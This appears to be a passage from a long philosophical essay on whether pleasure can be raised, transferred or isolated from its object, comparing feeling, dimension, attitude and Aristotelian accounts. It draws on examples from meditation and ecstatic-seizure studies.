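If Bramble is right, Ana's pleasure could still increase while the sounds stayed the same, because more of the feeling could fill them. Ben could have as much of the feeling as she does, but not in the same pattern. Perhaps Ana's pleasure swells each time the opening tune returns, and a tax form has no repeated tune to produce that pattern. The feeling could presumably also occur without any music, since a part can usually exist without the rest of the whole, as the sugar in a cup of tea can. But it would then have nothing to be scattered through and might not be much like enjoying a cello suite.

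### Pleasure as a dimension

C. D. Broad suggested an alternative in *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930). He thought experiences have a quality he called hedonic tone, which is either pleasant or unpleasant, and that a pleasure is any mental event whose tone is pleasant. Hope, for example, is an expectation with a pleasant tone, and remorse is a memory with an unpleasant one. To put pleasures and pains in a class of their own, alongside expectations and memories, would be like dividing people into men, women and blondes. Broad added that an event with hedonic tone always has other qualities. Duncker agreed, and called pleasure "essentially incomplete" because it can't exist unless some particular experience is pleasant.

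In "The Limits of Well-Being" (1992), Shelly Kagan compared pleasantness to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a chirping bird sound very different, but anyone can rank them by volume. Loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary, not an extra sound that all three contain, and Kagan suggests that pleasantness is likewise a dimension along which experiences vary. If so, the differences between hiking, listening to music and reading philosophy are no reason to doubt that people can rank them by pleasantness.

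Moen develops this into a full account, on which pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. He doesn't insist that every experience has a place on it, partly because it is unclear how an experience at zero would differ from one that wasn't on the dimension at all. Having two sides helps explain how pleasantness and unpleasantness can be opposites. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* takes from Chris Heathwood the problem that sensations don't usually have opposites. Middle C on a piano, for example, isn't the opposite of F sharp on a banjo. But movements in opposite directions from zero are opposites, as profit and loss are.

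The objections to treating pleasure as a separate feeling don't apply if it is a dimension of experience, as loudness is a dimension of sound. The sensation in a jammed finger is itself unpleasant, so there is only one thing to feel. Loudness doesn't distract people from music, and pleasantness needn't distract them from what they enjoy. Chocolate can be pleasant at the same time as a pinch is unpleasant, just as a flute can be soft while a drum is loud.

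Moen accepts that pleasure is an abstraction and, like McTaggart, thinks that people can still compare particular pleasures. In his example of the ships, McTaggart did not specify what people compare. Moen thinks they compare how far each experience lies from zero on the pleasant side.

If pleasantness is a dimension of experience, nobody could separate Ana's pleasure from all experience, just as nobody could separate loudness from all sound. But needing an experience is not quite the same as needing an object. Emily's cheerful Saturday mood might be an experience with a pleasant tone even if she isn't cheerful about anything.

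If pleasure is a separate feeling, it could in principle occur alone, whereas a dimension of experience could not. Broi points out that this is the main difference between the two accounts, and that introspection can't settle which is right. By attending to an experience, a person can learn what it is like, but not which parts of it could have existed without the others.

Raising looks easier, since someone can turn up a recording of Ana's suite without changing a note. Similarly, Moen thinks that the same experience can have different hedonic tones at different times. Children tend to dislike coffee and adults tend to like it, though the taste seems to be the same. This isn't very strong evidence, because an adult can compare what she tastes now only with an old memory, and coffee may have become less bitter to her.

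Moen's account also allows for limits on how pleasant or unpleasant an experience can be. Broad asked whether a mind could have felt exactly what we feel in a bad toothache, except that it was pleasant. He didn't answer, but Duncker thought that any kind of experience could be pleasant. Moen doubts that being burned could be. He calls the range of tones an experience could have its compatibility range, and leaves open how wide it is. The suite, as Ana now hears it, might be compatible with any tone from −5 to 10, or only with tones up to 7. If the limit is 7, her experience couldn't reach 8 unless she heard the suite differently.

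If pleasure is a dimension of experience, it can be transferred much as a separate feeling could. Rain can be exactly as loud as a cello, and if pleasantness varies only in degree, two experiences that rate 6 for pleasantness are pleasant in the same way. For the transfer to work, Ben would only need to enjoy filling in his form at 6, provided that such a task can be that pleasant.

### How far the loudness comparison holds

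Bramble objects that an experience doesn't depend on its pleasantness the way a sound depends on its loudness. Someone who gets bored and stops enjoying sitting in a park still has the experience of sitting there, but if she turns the volume of a tune down to nothing, she no longer hears the tune.

This difference is real, but it only shows that experiences can exist without pleasantness. Pleasantness might still be unable to exist without an experience, which is what matters for isolating it. A better comparison might be the vividness of a colour, which *An Honest Look* uses to illustrate views of this kind. If a photograph of a garden loses all its colour, the photograph remains, but the garden looks different because the roses are no longer red. Likewise, losing the pleasure might leave Ana with the experience of playing the suite but change how the suite strikes her.

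Roger Crisp made a different objection in a workshop draft, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003). He argued that calling pleasantness a dimension doesn't solve the heterogeneity problem. If we sorted sounds by volume, we would put a loud bell with a loud horn rather than with a quiet bell, because we can hear what the two loud sounds have in common. Crisp thought that people can't find a common feature like this in pleasant experiences.

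Calling pleasantness a "dimension" doesn't settle whether pleasures have something in common. Nobody has to be persuaded that loud sounds do, but philosophers have argued about pleasures for centuries. Still, people can sort experiences by how pleasant they are, as they do when they choose a dessert. Kagan can say that they are noticing a common dimension, while an opponent will say that they are noticing only what they like. The comparison with loudness shows that very different experiences could share a dimension of pleasantness, but other evidence is needed to show that they do.

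The most important question about raising loudness is whether it can change by itself. Turning up a recording also changes how it sounds in other ways. The ear is not very sensitive to quiet low notes, so a cello that sounds thin at low volume sounds fuller at a higher one. At very high volume, the music starts to hurt.

Soland (2021), in *Does Loudness Represent Sound Intensity?*, describes how loosely loudness is tied to a sound's physical intensity. Ten pure tones of 20 decibels, far enough apart in pitch, together have the same intensity as a single tone of 30 decibels but sound much louder, because they stimulate the auditory nerve more. Hearing a louder tone first can also reduce the loudness of a tone of the same pitch by up to half. In a brain-scanning study that Soland discusses, sounds that different listeners rated as similarly loud varied by almost 30 decibels, or nearly a thousandfold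 in intensity.

A tone can sound louder or softer depending on the tone before it, even though the tone itself, including its pitch and length, hasn't changed. How pleasant the suite is might likewise depend on something outside it. If so, it may be possible to raise Ana's pleasure without changing the rest of her experience.

But Soland's explanation of the evidence is less encouraging. She thinks loudness reflects how much attention a sound commands. If pleasantness worked like that, raising it would mean drawing more of Ana's attention to the music, and she might then hear things she had missed. Aydede's own account of pleasant sensations raises a similar worry. He thinks a taste is pleasant because of how the brain processes it, and that this processing can include filtering and amplifying what comes in from the senses. If so, making the taste more pleasant might also alter the taste.

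Some dimensions can't vary far without changing the rest of the experience. Brightness is a dimension of colour, and an orange patch that gets darker while its surroundings stay bright eventually looks brown. Similarly, Ana's pleasure might rise from 6 to 7 with little other change, but be unable to reach 9 unless the suite sounded like a different piece to her.

It also matters how the pleasure increases. A person who raises her voice changes its tone as well as its volume, whereas an amplifier can make a recorded whisper as loud as a shout and people will still hear it as a whisper. If Ana enjoys the suite more because she now plays it better, the rest of her experience has changed along with her pleasure, as tone changes with volume when someone shouts. Raising her pleasure alone would take something more like an amplifier. The comparison with loudness makes that idea intelligible, but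 experiments would have to show whether the brain has anything of the kind.

### One general quality or several tones

In the 2003 draft of *Hedonism reconsidered*, Crisp thought that a pleasant experience is one that the person desires for how it feels. In the published version, Crisp (2006) instead defends the older idea that enjoyment has a special feeling tone. In *Reasons and the Good*, published the same year, he compares this tone to colour. Red and blue share the general quality of being coloured, but nobody finds that quality by looking for a part that both contain. In Crisp's view, people who couldn't find a common feeling were comparing only the specific ways in which experiences are enjoyable, and had missed the general fact that they all feel good.

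Bramble answers that experiences of colour are alike because they are all visual, whereas pleasures can come through any of the senses or none. But a general quality doesn't have to belong to one sense. People can hear a rhythm, see it in a flashing light, or feel it tapped on their arm, and all three experiences are rhythmic. So Crisp's idea could still be right, even if colour may be a poor example of it.

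On Crisp's account, an experience cannot be pleasant without being pleasant in some specific way, just as a thing cannot be coloured without being some specific colour. So nobody could experience pleasantness by itself. It is less clear what counts as having the same pleasure in a different experience. For comparison, someone who asks a decorator to paint the kitchen the same colour as the hall wants the same shade, not just any colour or the same patch of paint. A name or number on a chart can identify that shade.

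No such chart exists for pleasures. If the specific way Ana's playing is pleasant includes the sound and feel of the cello, filling in a form can't be pleasant for Ben in that way. If it is something less specific, such as a calm, absorbed kind of pleasantness, perhaps it can. What it means to raise pleasantness is unclear for the same reason. An increase from 6 to 8 might be like turning up the light on a red wall, or more like repainting a pink wall red.

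Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, thinks that philosophers gave up on feelings too quickly. He finds no clear evidence that pleasures lack a common feeling. But if they do lack one, he thinks we should conclude that there are several hedonic tones. He adds that many pleasures probably mix more than one, which would help explain why the tones are so hard to identify.

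Suppose there are only two tones, serenity and excitement, and Ana's 6 consists of 4 points of serenity and 2 of excitement. If Ben enjoys his form at 6 but all 6 points are excitement, he has as much pleasure as she does in one sense, but not the same pleasure. Even "as much" assumes that a point of serenity equals a point of excitement, which needs explaining. Labukt thinks pleasant feelings are united by being good in themselves. If so, comparing amounts of serenity and excitement might require judging how good each one is, rather than measuring how much there is of any single feeling.

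There is also more than one way to raise Ana's pleasure by 2 points. Adding 2 points of excitement would give her 4 of each tone, but she would then have a noticeably different kind of pleasure. Keeping the same mixture would mean raising both tones in proportion, to about 5.3 and 2.7. It might be possible to isolate some tones but not others, since Labukt notes that some might be mere aspects of other experiences while others exist more independently.

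Several tones of pleasure would give hedonists a new reply to the story of Haydn and the oyster. If there is only one kind of pleasure, a hedonist must say that a life spent enjoying a warm bath is as good as a varied life with the same amount of enjoyment. If there are several, a hedonist could say that variety among them is good in itself. Labukt admits that this claim doesn't follow from there being several kinds and may be hard to justify.

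The table shows what each account implies about Ana's pleasure.

| Account | Raising it from 6 to 8 | Transferring it to Ben's tax form | Isolating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One separate feeling (Bentham, as Moen reads him) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| One feeling scattered through the experience (Bramble) | Possible | The same feeling and amount, but not the same pattern | Possible in principle |
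| A dimension of experience (Kagan, Moen) | Possible if 8 is within the experience's range | Possible if form-filling can be as pleasant as 6 | Impossible without some experience, though a mood with no object might do |
| A general quality with specific forms (Crisp) | Unclear, since the specific form might change | The general quality, but perhaps not the specific form | Impossible without a specific form |
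| Several hedonic tones (Labukt) | Possible, but the mixture may change | Only with the same mixture of tones | Perhaps possible for some tones |

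## Pleasure as an attitude, and pleasures that seem to have no object

A sunbather and someone drinking cold beer may have no feeling in common, but each likes what they are feeling. On an attitude view, this liking makes both experiences pleasant, and without it the same sensations would not be pleasures.

Heathwood argues for this in an encyclopedia article by describing a creature that has the supposed special feeling of pleasure but isn't attracted to it at all, and has the feeling of pain but isn't bothered by it. It would be odd to say that this creature was enjoying itself or suffering. If that is right, no feeling is enough for pleasure unless the one who has it welcomes it.

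### Three definitions

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick looked for a quality common to all his pleasures and found none. He instead defined pleasure as a feeling that a person apprehends as desirable while having it. By "desirable" he meant worth desiring, not merely desired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the definition as meaning that an experience is pleasant to the extent that the way it feels is by itself a reason to want it. Sidgwick also considered defining pleasure by its power to motivate people, but he rejected this because excitement often adds more to motivation than to pleasure, so the definition would get the amounts of pleasure wrong.

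Sidgwick still thought that a pleasure is a feeling. For Feldman, it is the attitude of being pleased that something is so, which he compares to belief. Ana, for example, is pleased that she is playing her suite. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pleasure and the Good Life*, Feldman counts a sensation as a sensory pleasure when the person who has it takes pleasure, at that time, in the fact that it is occurring. The intensity of this attitude, rather than that of the sensation, counts toward the person's good. Someone with very austere tastes could therefore have no pleasant sensations, be pleased about that, and have a life full of pleasure.

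Feldman can also add up pleasures and subtract displeasures. Skidelsky, in *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, quotes Feldman's later definition of happiness, on which a person is happy at a moment if and only if they take more pleasure than displeasure in things at that moment. Their happiness over a longer period is the integral of pleasure minus displeasure.

The third definition uses desire, in the broad sense of favouring something. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) starts from the idea that a sensation is pleasant if the person wants to be having it, then corrects this idea in three steps.

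- Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working. The sting still hurts. So the person has to want the sensation for its own sake.
- A man goes looking for a sugary cereal he loved as a child. He gets exactly the taste he wanted and finds it much too sweet. So he has to want the sensation while he is having it.
- Someone might wish he were smelling roses when he is in fact smelling them without realising it. So the desire has to be about that very sensation, and not just about some sensation of that kind.

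Philosophers call a desire of this last sort *de re*, meaning "about the thing". The finished definition is this:

> A sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if, at that time, the person feeling it wants that very sensation to be occurring then, for its own sake.

Aquinas would have objected that nobody can want what he already has. Heathwood answers with the example of a miser whose dirty car is out in the rain. If a neighbour assumes the miser would rather have the car in the garage, the miser can truthfully say that he wants it right where it is. The definition covers only sensations, but Heathwood hopes to explain enjoying an activity and being pleased about a fact in terms of desire as well.

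### A stronger attitude to the same thing

If every pleasure is an attitude to something, or a sensation that somebody has an attitude to, then pleasure cannot be separated from its object. An attitude needs an object, just as nobody can want without wanting something. But the object need not be real. On Feldman's view, a fan can be pleased that her team won even when it lost.

Transferring pleasure to a different object looks easy, because the attitude is the same in every pleasure and only its object varies. If Ben is as pleased to be filling in his tax form as Ana is to be playing the cello, he has the same attitude to the same degree, even if he hears no cello.

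Raising Ana's pleasure also looks possible, because an attitude can get stronger while its object stays the same. A voter can become more confident that one candidate will win without changing what she believes. Derek Parfit thought that a pleasure is greater the more the person wants it while having it. On his view, Ana's pleasure would rise from 6 to 8 if she came to want the experience of playing that much more.

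Sidgwick's definition is more restrictive. If how an experience feels determines how desirable it is, two experiences that feel exactly alike must be equally desirable. Ana might judge playing more desirable on one day than on another even if it felt the same on both, but one of her judgements would be wrong. Increasing her pleasure without such a mistake would require changing how playing feels.

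### Hedonic inversion

If Feldman is right, the attitude has no feeling of its own. Then when Ana's pleasure rises from 6 to 8 while everything she hears and feels stays the same, her 8 feels exactly like her 6, which makes the rise a strange sort of improvement.

The philosopher Guy Kahane described an extreme version, which he called hedonic inversion. Two people have exactly the same experiences, but one person's are very pleasant and the other's very unpleasant. Pallies and Dietz imagine Bob, who has painful haemorrhoids, loses his job, gets soaked in freezing rain, breaks a toe, is left by his girlfriend, thinks he is a fraud and cries himself to sleep. Twin Bob's day is just like Bob's from the inside, thoughts included. If pleasure is only, say, a disposition to try to keep things going as they are, Twin Bob might have that disposition all day and so have a wonderful time. Pallies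 and Dietz say they don't know what it would mean for this to be true.

An attitude theorist could reply that a difference in attitude would soon affect what the two men think about. Someone who wants to stay at an amusement park, for example, starts to wonder which ride has the shortest queue. But this would only make inversion unlikely, and the objection is that it should be impossible.

Differences in taste seem to offer a better reply. Heathwood loves vindaloo and his mother finds it painful, though the curry may produce the same sensations in both of them. Pallies and Dietz answer that even if two people taste the same thing, their overall experiences may differ. Someone who hates beer may feel disgust in addition to tasting the beer. This seems right, so ordinary disagreements about food don't show that inversion ever happens.

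The attitude theorist can avoid inversion by saying that being attracted to something always involves a feeling. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, recommends something like this to Feldman. But then all pleasures involve feelings of attraction, and attitude theorists have usually argued against feeling views by saying that they can find no feeling common to all pleasures. They could reply that feelings of attraction, such as enthusiasm and yearning, aren't all alike, but a defender of feeling views can say the same about feelings of pleasure. Pallies and Dietz therefore argue that attitude theorists must either accept inversion or give up their main argument against feeling views.

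The dilemma doesn't refute attitude views, since someone might hold one for other reasons, but it does make it hard to believe that pleasantness can rise in a way nobody can feel. Pallies and Dietz claim only that *extreme* differences in pleasantness require some difference in experience, but their claim also counts against small unfelt rises, such as one from 6 to 8. If each of ten such rises left Ana's experience exactly the same, all ten together would too, and the total difference would be extreme.

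Some philosophers treat the attitude as part of the experience. Brax (2009), in *Hedonism as the Explanation of Value*, describes pleasures as experiences partly made up of a preference for them. If Ana's preference grew stronger, her experience would necessarily change, though the cello could still sound the same to her. This view avoids inversion, and it would make raising much like intensifying a feeling.

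### Which comes first, the wanting or the pleasure

Most people would probably say that they want a sensation because it is pleasant, but a desire theory seems to need the sensation to be pleasant because they want it. Stuart Rachels made the same point about unpleasantness. If an unpleasant feeling is one that a person wants to end, then saying that she wants it to end because it is unpleasant means that she wants it to end because she wants it to end.

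Heathwood replies that the ordinary answer is often true on his theory. When someone walks to a pub because he will find the taste of beer pleasant, he wants the taste now because he expects to want it, for its own sake, when he gets it. These are two desires at two times, so the explanation isn't circular. But the drinker also wants the taste while he is tasting it, and here Heathwood accepts the less intuitive answer. He thinks this does little harm to his theory, because it isn't hard to believe that if Zoe hadn't wanted to be tasting her peach, the taste would not have been pleasant.

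This is also plausible on the opposite view. If Zoe wants the taste because it is pleasant, her not wanting it would suggest that it wasn't pleasant. To tell the two views apart, we would have to imagine that the peach tastes and feels exactly the same to her, but she doesn't want the taste. It is much less obvious that the pleasure would be gone in that case, and anyone who finds hedonic inversion absurd will probably deny that it would.

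There also seem to be desires without pleasure. Feldman imagines a scientist who makes himself dizzy to study dizziness. Over the years he loses interest in the research and comes to want the dizziness for its own sake, but it may still be unpleasant. Heathwood doubts this. He argues that if the scientist favours the sensation and can give no further reason, then he is attracted to it, which means he likes it and so finds it pleasant. Finding dizziness pleasant would be odd, but no odder than wanting it for its own sake.

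The step about liking is the weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers use "liking" for a state that already involves pleasure, and others use it for any favourable attitude. The scientist certainly has a favourable attitude to his dizziness, but Feldman and Heathwood disagree about whether he likes it in the sense that involves pleasure. Compulsive scratching raises the same difficulty, since someone can badly want to keep scratching, be able to, and get no pleasure from it.

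### The low-spirited scholar

The medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus, and later William of Ockham, discussed a case in which the attitude seems to be present but the pleasure is missing. A scholar thinks of something he wholeheartedly accepts as good. Normally he would enjoy it, but he is too depressed to feel any pleasure. Ockham concluded that pleasure is distinct from the loving acceptance that usually causes it.

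An attitude theorist can reply that the scholar lacks the attitude pleasure requires. He may judge the thing good, and would vote for it, but he isn't *attracted* to it. This is a fair reply, since people approve of many things they aren't attracted to. But the theorist then has to explain what attraction adds to approval. If it adds a feeling, the view faces the second half of Pallies and Dietz's dilemma. If it adds only a stronger tendency to pursue the thing, the scholar might have that too, and pursue it every day without enjoying it.

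Other medieval philosophers denied that there were two things to separate. Some added a second act of love, directed at the first, so that a person takes pleasure in his own loving. The scholar might then love the good thing without loving his love of it. This accounts for the case, but only depression seems to explain why the second love fails.

There are also problems with comparing pleasure to belief. Depression reduces people's capacity for pleasure in general, and antidepressants can restore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no illness removes all of a person's beliefs while leaving her other attitudes alone, and that no drug brings beliefs back. Pleasure also spreads from one thing to another, as when good news makes lunch taste better, whereas a belief about the news can't become a belief about the lunch. This fits Ockham's view that thought supplies an object,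 the will accepts it and pleasure often follows. If he was right, the object belongs first to the thought and the acceptance, and the pleasure has an object only because of what caused it.

### True and false pleasures

Many pleasures depend on what a person believes. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates argues that such pleasures can be false, just as beliefs can. Wolfsdorf (2020) explains the argument through Plato's image of a painter in the soul. A man believes he will be rich. The painter makes a picture of him enjoying the money, and he takes pleasure in the picture. If he will never get the money, his belief is false, and so are the picture based on it and the whole made up of the picture and his pleasure in it.

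The obvious objection is that only the picture is false, since the man really is enjoying himself. *Pleasure and Illusion* (1992) instead reads Plato as saying that such pleasures are false because they exist only through an illusion and lack their proper object, not because they misrepresent anything. Strohl, in *A Unified Interpretation of the Varieties of False Pleasure in Plato's Philebus*, points out another puzzle. Socrates wants to know what part pleasure should play in the best life, but he argues from the very special case of someone looking forward to a pleasure that won't come.

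Not every pleasure depends on a belief about its object. Skidelsky imagines Mary, who is enjoying what she thinks is the hanging of the highwayman Dick Turpin. Someone tells her that Turpin has escaped and that this is another man. Mary doesn't mind, because she simply enjoys hangings. Her friend Chloe, whose brother Turpin killed, is enjoying the execution of her brother's murderer, so her enjoyment has to stop when she hears the news. Elizabeth Anscombe called Mary's kind "enjoyment of substance" and Chloe's "enjoyment of fact". Skidelsky distinguishes both from being happy *about* something. A person can be happy about a tennis match she has only read about, but she is irrational if she sees nothing good in the result. To enjoy a match, she has to follow it somehow, but she needn't think it good at all.

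Ana's pleasure could be of either kind. Suppose she learns that her edition of the suite is full of an editor's changes. She can go on as before if she was enjoying the sound of what she played, but not if she was enjoying being faithful to the composer. In the second case, nobody could keep her pleasure at 6, or raise it to 8, without also keeping her belief that she is being faithful. Someone who wanted to give Ben the kind of pleasure Chloe has would have to give him a belief to go with it.

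Bernard Williams's "Pleasure and Belief" (1959), part of a symposium with Errol Bedford, discusses how the two are connected. Williams thought of pleasure as a kind of attention, though not just any kind, since unpleasant things hold people's attention too. This would help explain why belief matters, since what a person believes about a painting affects what she looks for in it, and so what she can enjoy in it.

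Goldstein (1979), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion*, argues that pleasure isn't a kind of attention. Someone canoeing through dangerous water may be completely absorbed and also terrified. Nobody can enjoy music without being aware of it, but attention may only be needed for the music to have its effect. Similarly, a noise usually can't give someone a headache unless she hears it, yet a headache is not a way of attending to a noise. This bears on whether pleasure can be separated from its object, because people often infer that pleasure needs an object from the fact that enjoying music requires music. That is no better than inferring that headaches need an object because getting one from a noise requires a noise.

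### What a rider enjoys

Anscombe's example of enjoying a ride with someone is a problem for Feldman's view. A woman may be bored or sore and so not enjoy the ride, yet still be pleased that she is riding with this person. On his view, enjoying the ride is being pleased that she is riding, so she would have to both have and lack the same attitude to the same fact, which is impossible.

Feldman might say that she thinks of the fact in two ways, as she experiences it while riding and as she reflects on it, and is pleased with it only in the second way. This may work, but then the object of her pleasure is no longer the fact alone. It seems simpler to treat activities as the objects of pleasure and say that she enjoys reflecting that she is riding but doesn't enjoy riding. This account also works for puppies and babies, which enjoy running about or sucking but probably don't have attitudes toward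 facts.

It also handles a more difficult pair of pleasures. Thomas Hobbes wrongly believed that he had worked out how to square the circle. He could enjoy contemplating the supposed theorem and also enjoy the thought that he himself had found it. As he stopped thinking about geometry and started to feel proud, the first pleasure would shrink and the second would grow. If he had rated his overall pleasure with a single number, that number might not have changed.

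Skidelsky thinks Feldman went wrong by relying on the words "pleased that". A schoolboy can be pleased that he got only three strokes of the cane without feeling any pleasure, because he means only that he'd rather have had three than six. If Skidelsky is right, the attitude that matters is enjoying something one is experiencing, which is much less like belief than Feldman supposed.

### Good moods

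Pleasures that seem to have no object are a problem for every view on which pleasure needs one. For example, Emily woke up cheerful one Saturday but wasn't cheerful about anything. The same problem arises when people enjoy a nap or a daydream.

The philosopher Peter Goldie replied that moods do have objects, only less specific ones. Skidelsky agrees. Someone in a happy mood is disposed to be happy about many things, or about things in general. She warms to a dull old man on the bus and forgives an insult she received that morning. Skidelsky adds that moods should fit the facts to some extent. If a friend's death doesn't lessen someone's good mood, there is something wrong with her or she is refusing to face the death.

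This describes good moods well, but it doesn't show that they have objects. Someone can be disposed to be happy about things without yet being happy about any of them. Emily may feel good before she gets out of bed or thinks of anyone on the bus. A mood can also be out of place without being about anything, just as a bright yellow dress can be out of place at a funeral.

If Emily is cheerful about everything, it should be possible to say what being cheerful about nothing would be and how it would differ. If no difference is possible, "everything" only guarantees that her cheerfulness has an object. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related point against Feldman. Every mood may have a hidden object, but it may also have a hidden feeling that is hard to examine, and Feldman rejected such feelings because he couldn't find them.

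The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a version of the attitude view that doesn't need objects. Pleasure might be a stance of openness or welcome, which can attach to whatever comes along but can also exist when nothing has. Emily could have this stance before there is anything for her to welcome. Psychologists who study mood usually allow for something similar, and treat diffuse good feeling as having no object until the person finds one for it. On this view, pleasure occurs in isolation from objects all the time, without the need for a laboratory.

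### Absorbed meditation

Jhana is a state of deep concentration that some Buddhists practise, and it can bring intense joy while the meditator sits still with closed eyes. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty and colleagues (2013) recorded one experienced practitioner's brain activity with scans and scalp electrodes. His joy coincided with activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The researchers considered three ways he might have been stimulating that system by outside means, and rejected all of them.

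In a more recent and thorough study, *Dynamic Brain States Underlying Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation*, Treves and colleagues (2025) scanned one meditator during 27 runs of jhana in a high-field scanner and collected the meditator's reports of the experience. As the meditator went deeper, a pattern of widespread connection across the brain became less common, and the meditator reported wider attention and fainter bodily sensations.

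These studies show that someone can produce great joy without a pleasant stimulus, but not that the joy has no object. In one common method, the meditator begins with the breath, then moves her attention to a pleasant sensation in the body and keeps it there. That sensation is an object, and by Heathwood's definition it is a sensory pleasure if she wants it for its own sake. There is less and less to attend to in the later stages, but in traditional descriptions the strong joy belongs to the early stages and gives way to contentment and then to a calm that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Each study also had only one practitioner, so we can't tell how far other people's experiences would match.

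### Ecstatic seizures

A few people with epilepsy feel bliss in the first seconds of a seizure. Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, gave such seizures to Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot*. In *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, Picard and Craig (2009) collected descriptions from five patients, who spoke of intense well-being and heightened self-awareness. The condition is rare, and a 2016 review by Gschwind and Picard counted 52 reported patients.

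Doctors have also brought on the feeling by stimulating the brain. Picard, Scavarda and Bartolomei (2013), in *Induction of a Sense of Bliss by Electrical Stimulation of the Anterior Insula*, describe a young woman with ecstatic seizures who had electrodes in her brain for medical reasons. When doctors stimulated her anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, she felt the bliss she felt at the start of her seizures.

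The cause of the bliss is plainly not its object, since patients aren't blissful about their insulas. But the bliss often comes with a sense of certainty, as if everything suddenly made sense. Someone who thinks every pleasure has an object can say that the patient is happy that everything makes sense. She may be wrong about that, as Plato's man was wrong about his money, but her pleasure would still have an object.

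That would be convincing if the certainty came first and the bliss followed. But the seizure might produce both at once. Or it might produce the bliss, and the certainty might come from the patient's attempt to make sense of it. Patients describe these few seconds from memory, so their descriptions are a poor guide to the order. Some patients also seem to be certain without being able to say what they are certain of, which is unusual. If certainty can occur without a definite object, its presence doesn't prove that the bliss has one. The best evidence for pleasure without an object would come from patients who feel the bliss without any certainty.

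## Pleasure as part of doing something well

A patient having an ecstatic seizure feels bliss without doing anything. Aristotle started instead from people engaged in activities such as looking at a view, working out a proof or listening to music, and he thought that their pleasure belongs to the activity. If he was right, Ana's pleasure in the cello is an aspect of how she plays it, and so more than a favourable attitude towards it.

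### Aristotle's two accounts

Aristotle discusses pleasure twice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and the two discussions don't quite agree. In Book VII he argues against Plato's view that pleasure is the perception of a lack being filled, as when a thirsty person drinks. Aristotle objects that someone can enjoy thinking about a problem without having lacked anything. He adds that people whose bodies are recovering enjoy sharp and bitter things they wouldn't otherwise enjoy, and he takes this as a sign that recovery is pleasant only incidentally. He proposes instead that pleasure is the unimpeded activity of a natural disposition.

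"Activity" here means using an ability one already has. Wolfsdorf, in *Ancient and Contemporary Philosophical Conceptions of Pleasure*, compares this to a computer waking from sleep mode. The activity is unimpeded if the ability is in good condition and nothing in the circumstances interferes with it. For example, someone with good eyes sees without impediment in daylight but not in fog.

In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that pleasure completes the activity, "as the bloom of youth does" those in their prime, whereas earlier he said that pleasure *is* the activity. He explains how by comparing a doctor, who makes someone healthy by treating him, with health, which makes him healthy by being the condition he is in. Good eyes and a beautiful view bring about perfect seeing, as a doctor brings about health, but pleasure completes the seeing in some other way.

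Elizabeth Anscombe thought that Aristotle was reduced to "sheer babble" because he held that pleasure is neither the same as the activity nor separate from it. Wolfsdorf is kinder in *Aristotle on Pleasure and Ἐνέργεια*, but he thinks that in Book VII Aristotle confuses enjoyment with what a person enjoys, as if enjoying an ice cream were the same as eating it. In Book X, he argues, Aristotle corrects this but never says what pleasure is. It can't be perception or thought, since it accompanies both, and it can't be desire, which comes before the activity. Wolfsdorf suspects that pleasure didn't fit any of the mental states on Aristotle's list.

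In Book X, Aristotle notes that a pleasure is so close to its activity that people dispute whether the two are the same. He thinks they seem the same only because neither is found without the other. So he would not have accepted that Ana's pleasure is her playing just because the two always occur together.

### Proper and alien pleasures

In the fifth chapter of Book X, Aristotle argues that each kind of activity has its own kind of pleasure. He begins with the idea that different kinds of things are completed by different things, as a painting and a house are made perfect by different features. Thinking differs in kind from perceiving, and seeing from hearing, so the pleasures that complete these activities must differ too.

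He then points out that people do things better when they enjoy them. Those who enjoy geometry understand its propositions better and become geometers, and those who are fond of music or building make progress in it. He calls the pleasure that strengthens an activity in this way its proper pleasure, and infers that the proper pleasures of different activities differ in kind.

Pleasures from other sources hinder an activity instead of helping it. People who love the flute can't follow an argument if they overhear a flute, and people in the theatre eat the most sweets when the actors are bad. Aristotle says that these alien pleasures do almost what pain does. A man who would rather listen to the flute stops arguing, just as a man who finds sums painful stops doing them. If the pleasure of the flute were the same in kind as the pleasure of the argument, it should have helped him to argue.

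That last inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose a man works some days for a baker and some for a printer, and the baker doubles his pay. He will probably bake more and print less, even though both jobs pay him in the same kind of money. In the same way, pleasure could be a single kind of feeling that draws people towards whatever they are getting it from.

Strohl considers a reply of this kind in *Aristotle on the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*. He answers that someone who enjoys music and conversation together doesn't seem to have two instances of one feeling, just as someone who is nervous about both a talk and a blood test simply feels nervous. This may be true of nervousness, but people can have a toothache and a sore knee at once. The reply also doesn't require two feelings. Someone could have a single feeling of pleasure and still know which activity contributes more to it, as the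 worker could have his wages put into one account and still know which employer pays more.

The examples of the flute and the sweets show that pleasures compete and that each one supports the activity it comes from, but not that pleasures differ in kind. To show that, Aristotle has to rely on his first step, which depends on his account of what pleasure is.

### Pleasure as the perfection of an activity

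Strohl thinks Book X does contain a clear account. On his reading, pleasure is the perfection of a perfect activity, and an activity is perfect when the condition of a person's ability fits its object. He can see a mountain from his office window and usually takes no pleasure in it. But on some days, when he is in an appreciative mood and the light is golden, he suddenly sees it perfectly. The pleasure is whatever makes this seeing different from his ordinary seeing of the mountain, not a reward that follows it.

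Strohl calls the claim that pleasures vary in kind with their activities the Covariance Thesis. He illustrates it with a bed, which is perfect if it is soft and supportive, and a blender, which is perfect if it liquefies things quickly and quietly. Nobody would expect to find one ingredient of perfection in both. On this view, the heterogeneity problem disappears, because reading a Russian novel and eating a cupcake should give pleasures that feel nothing alike.

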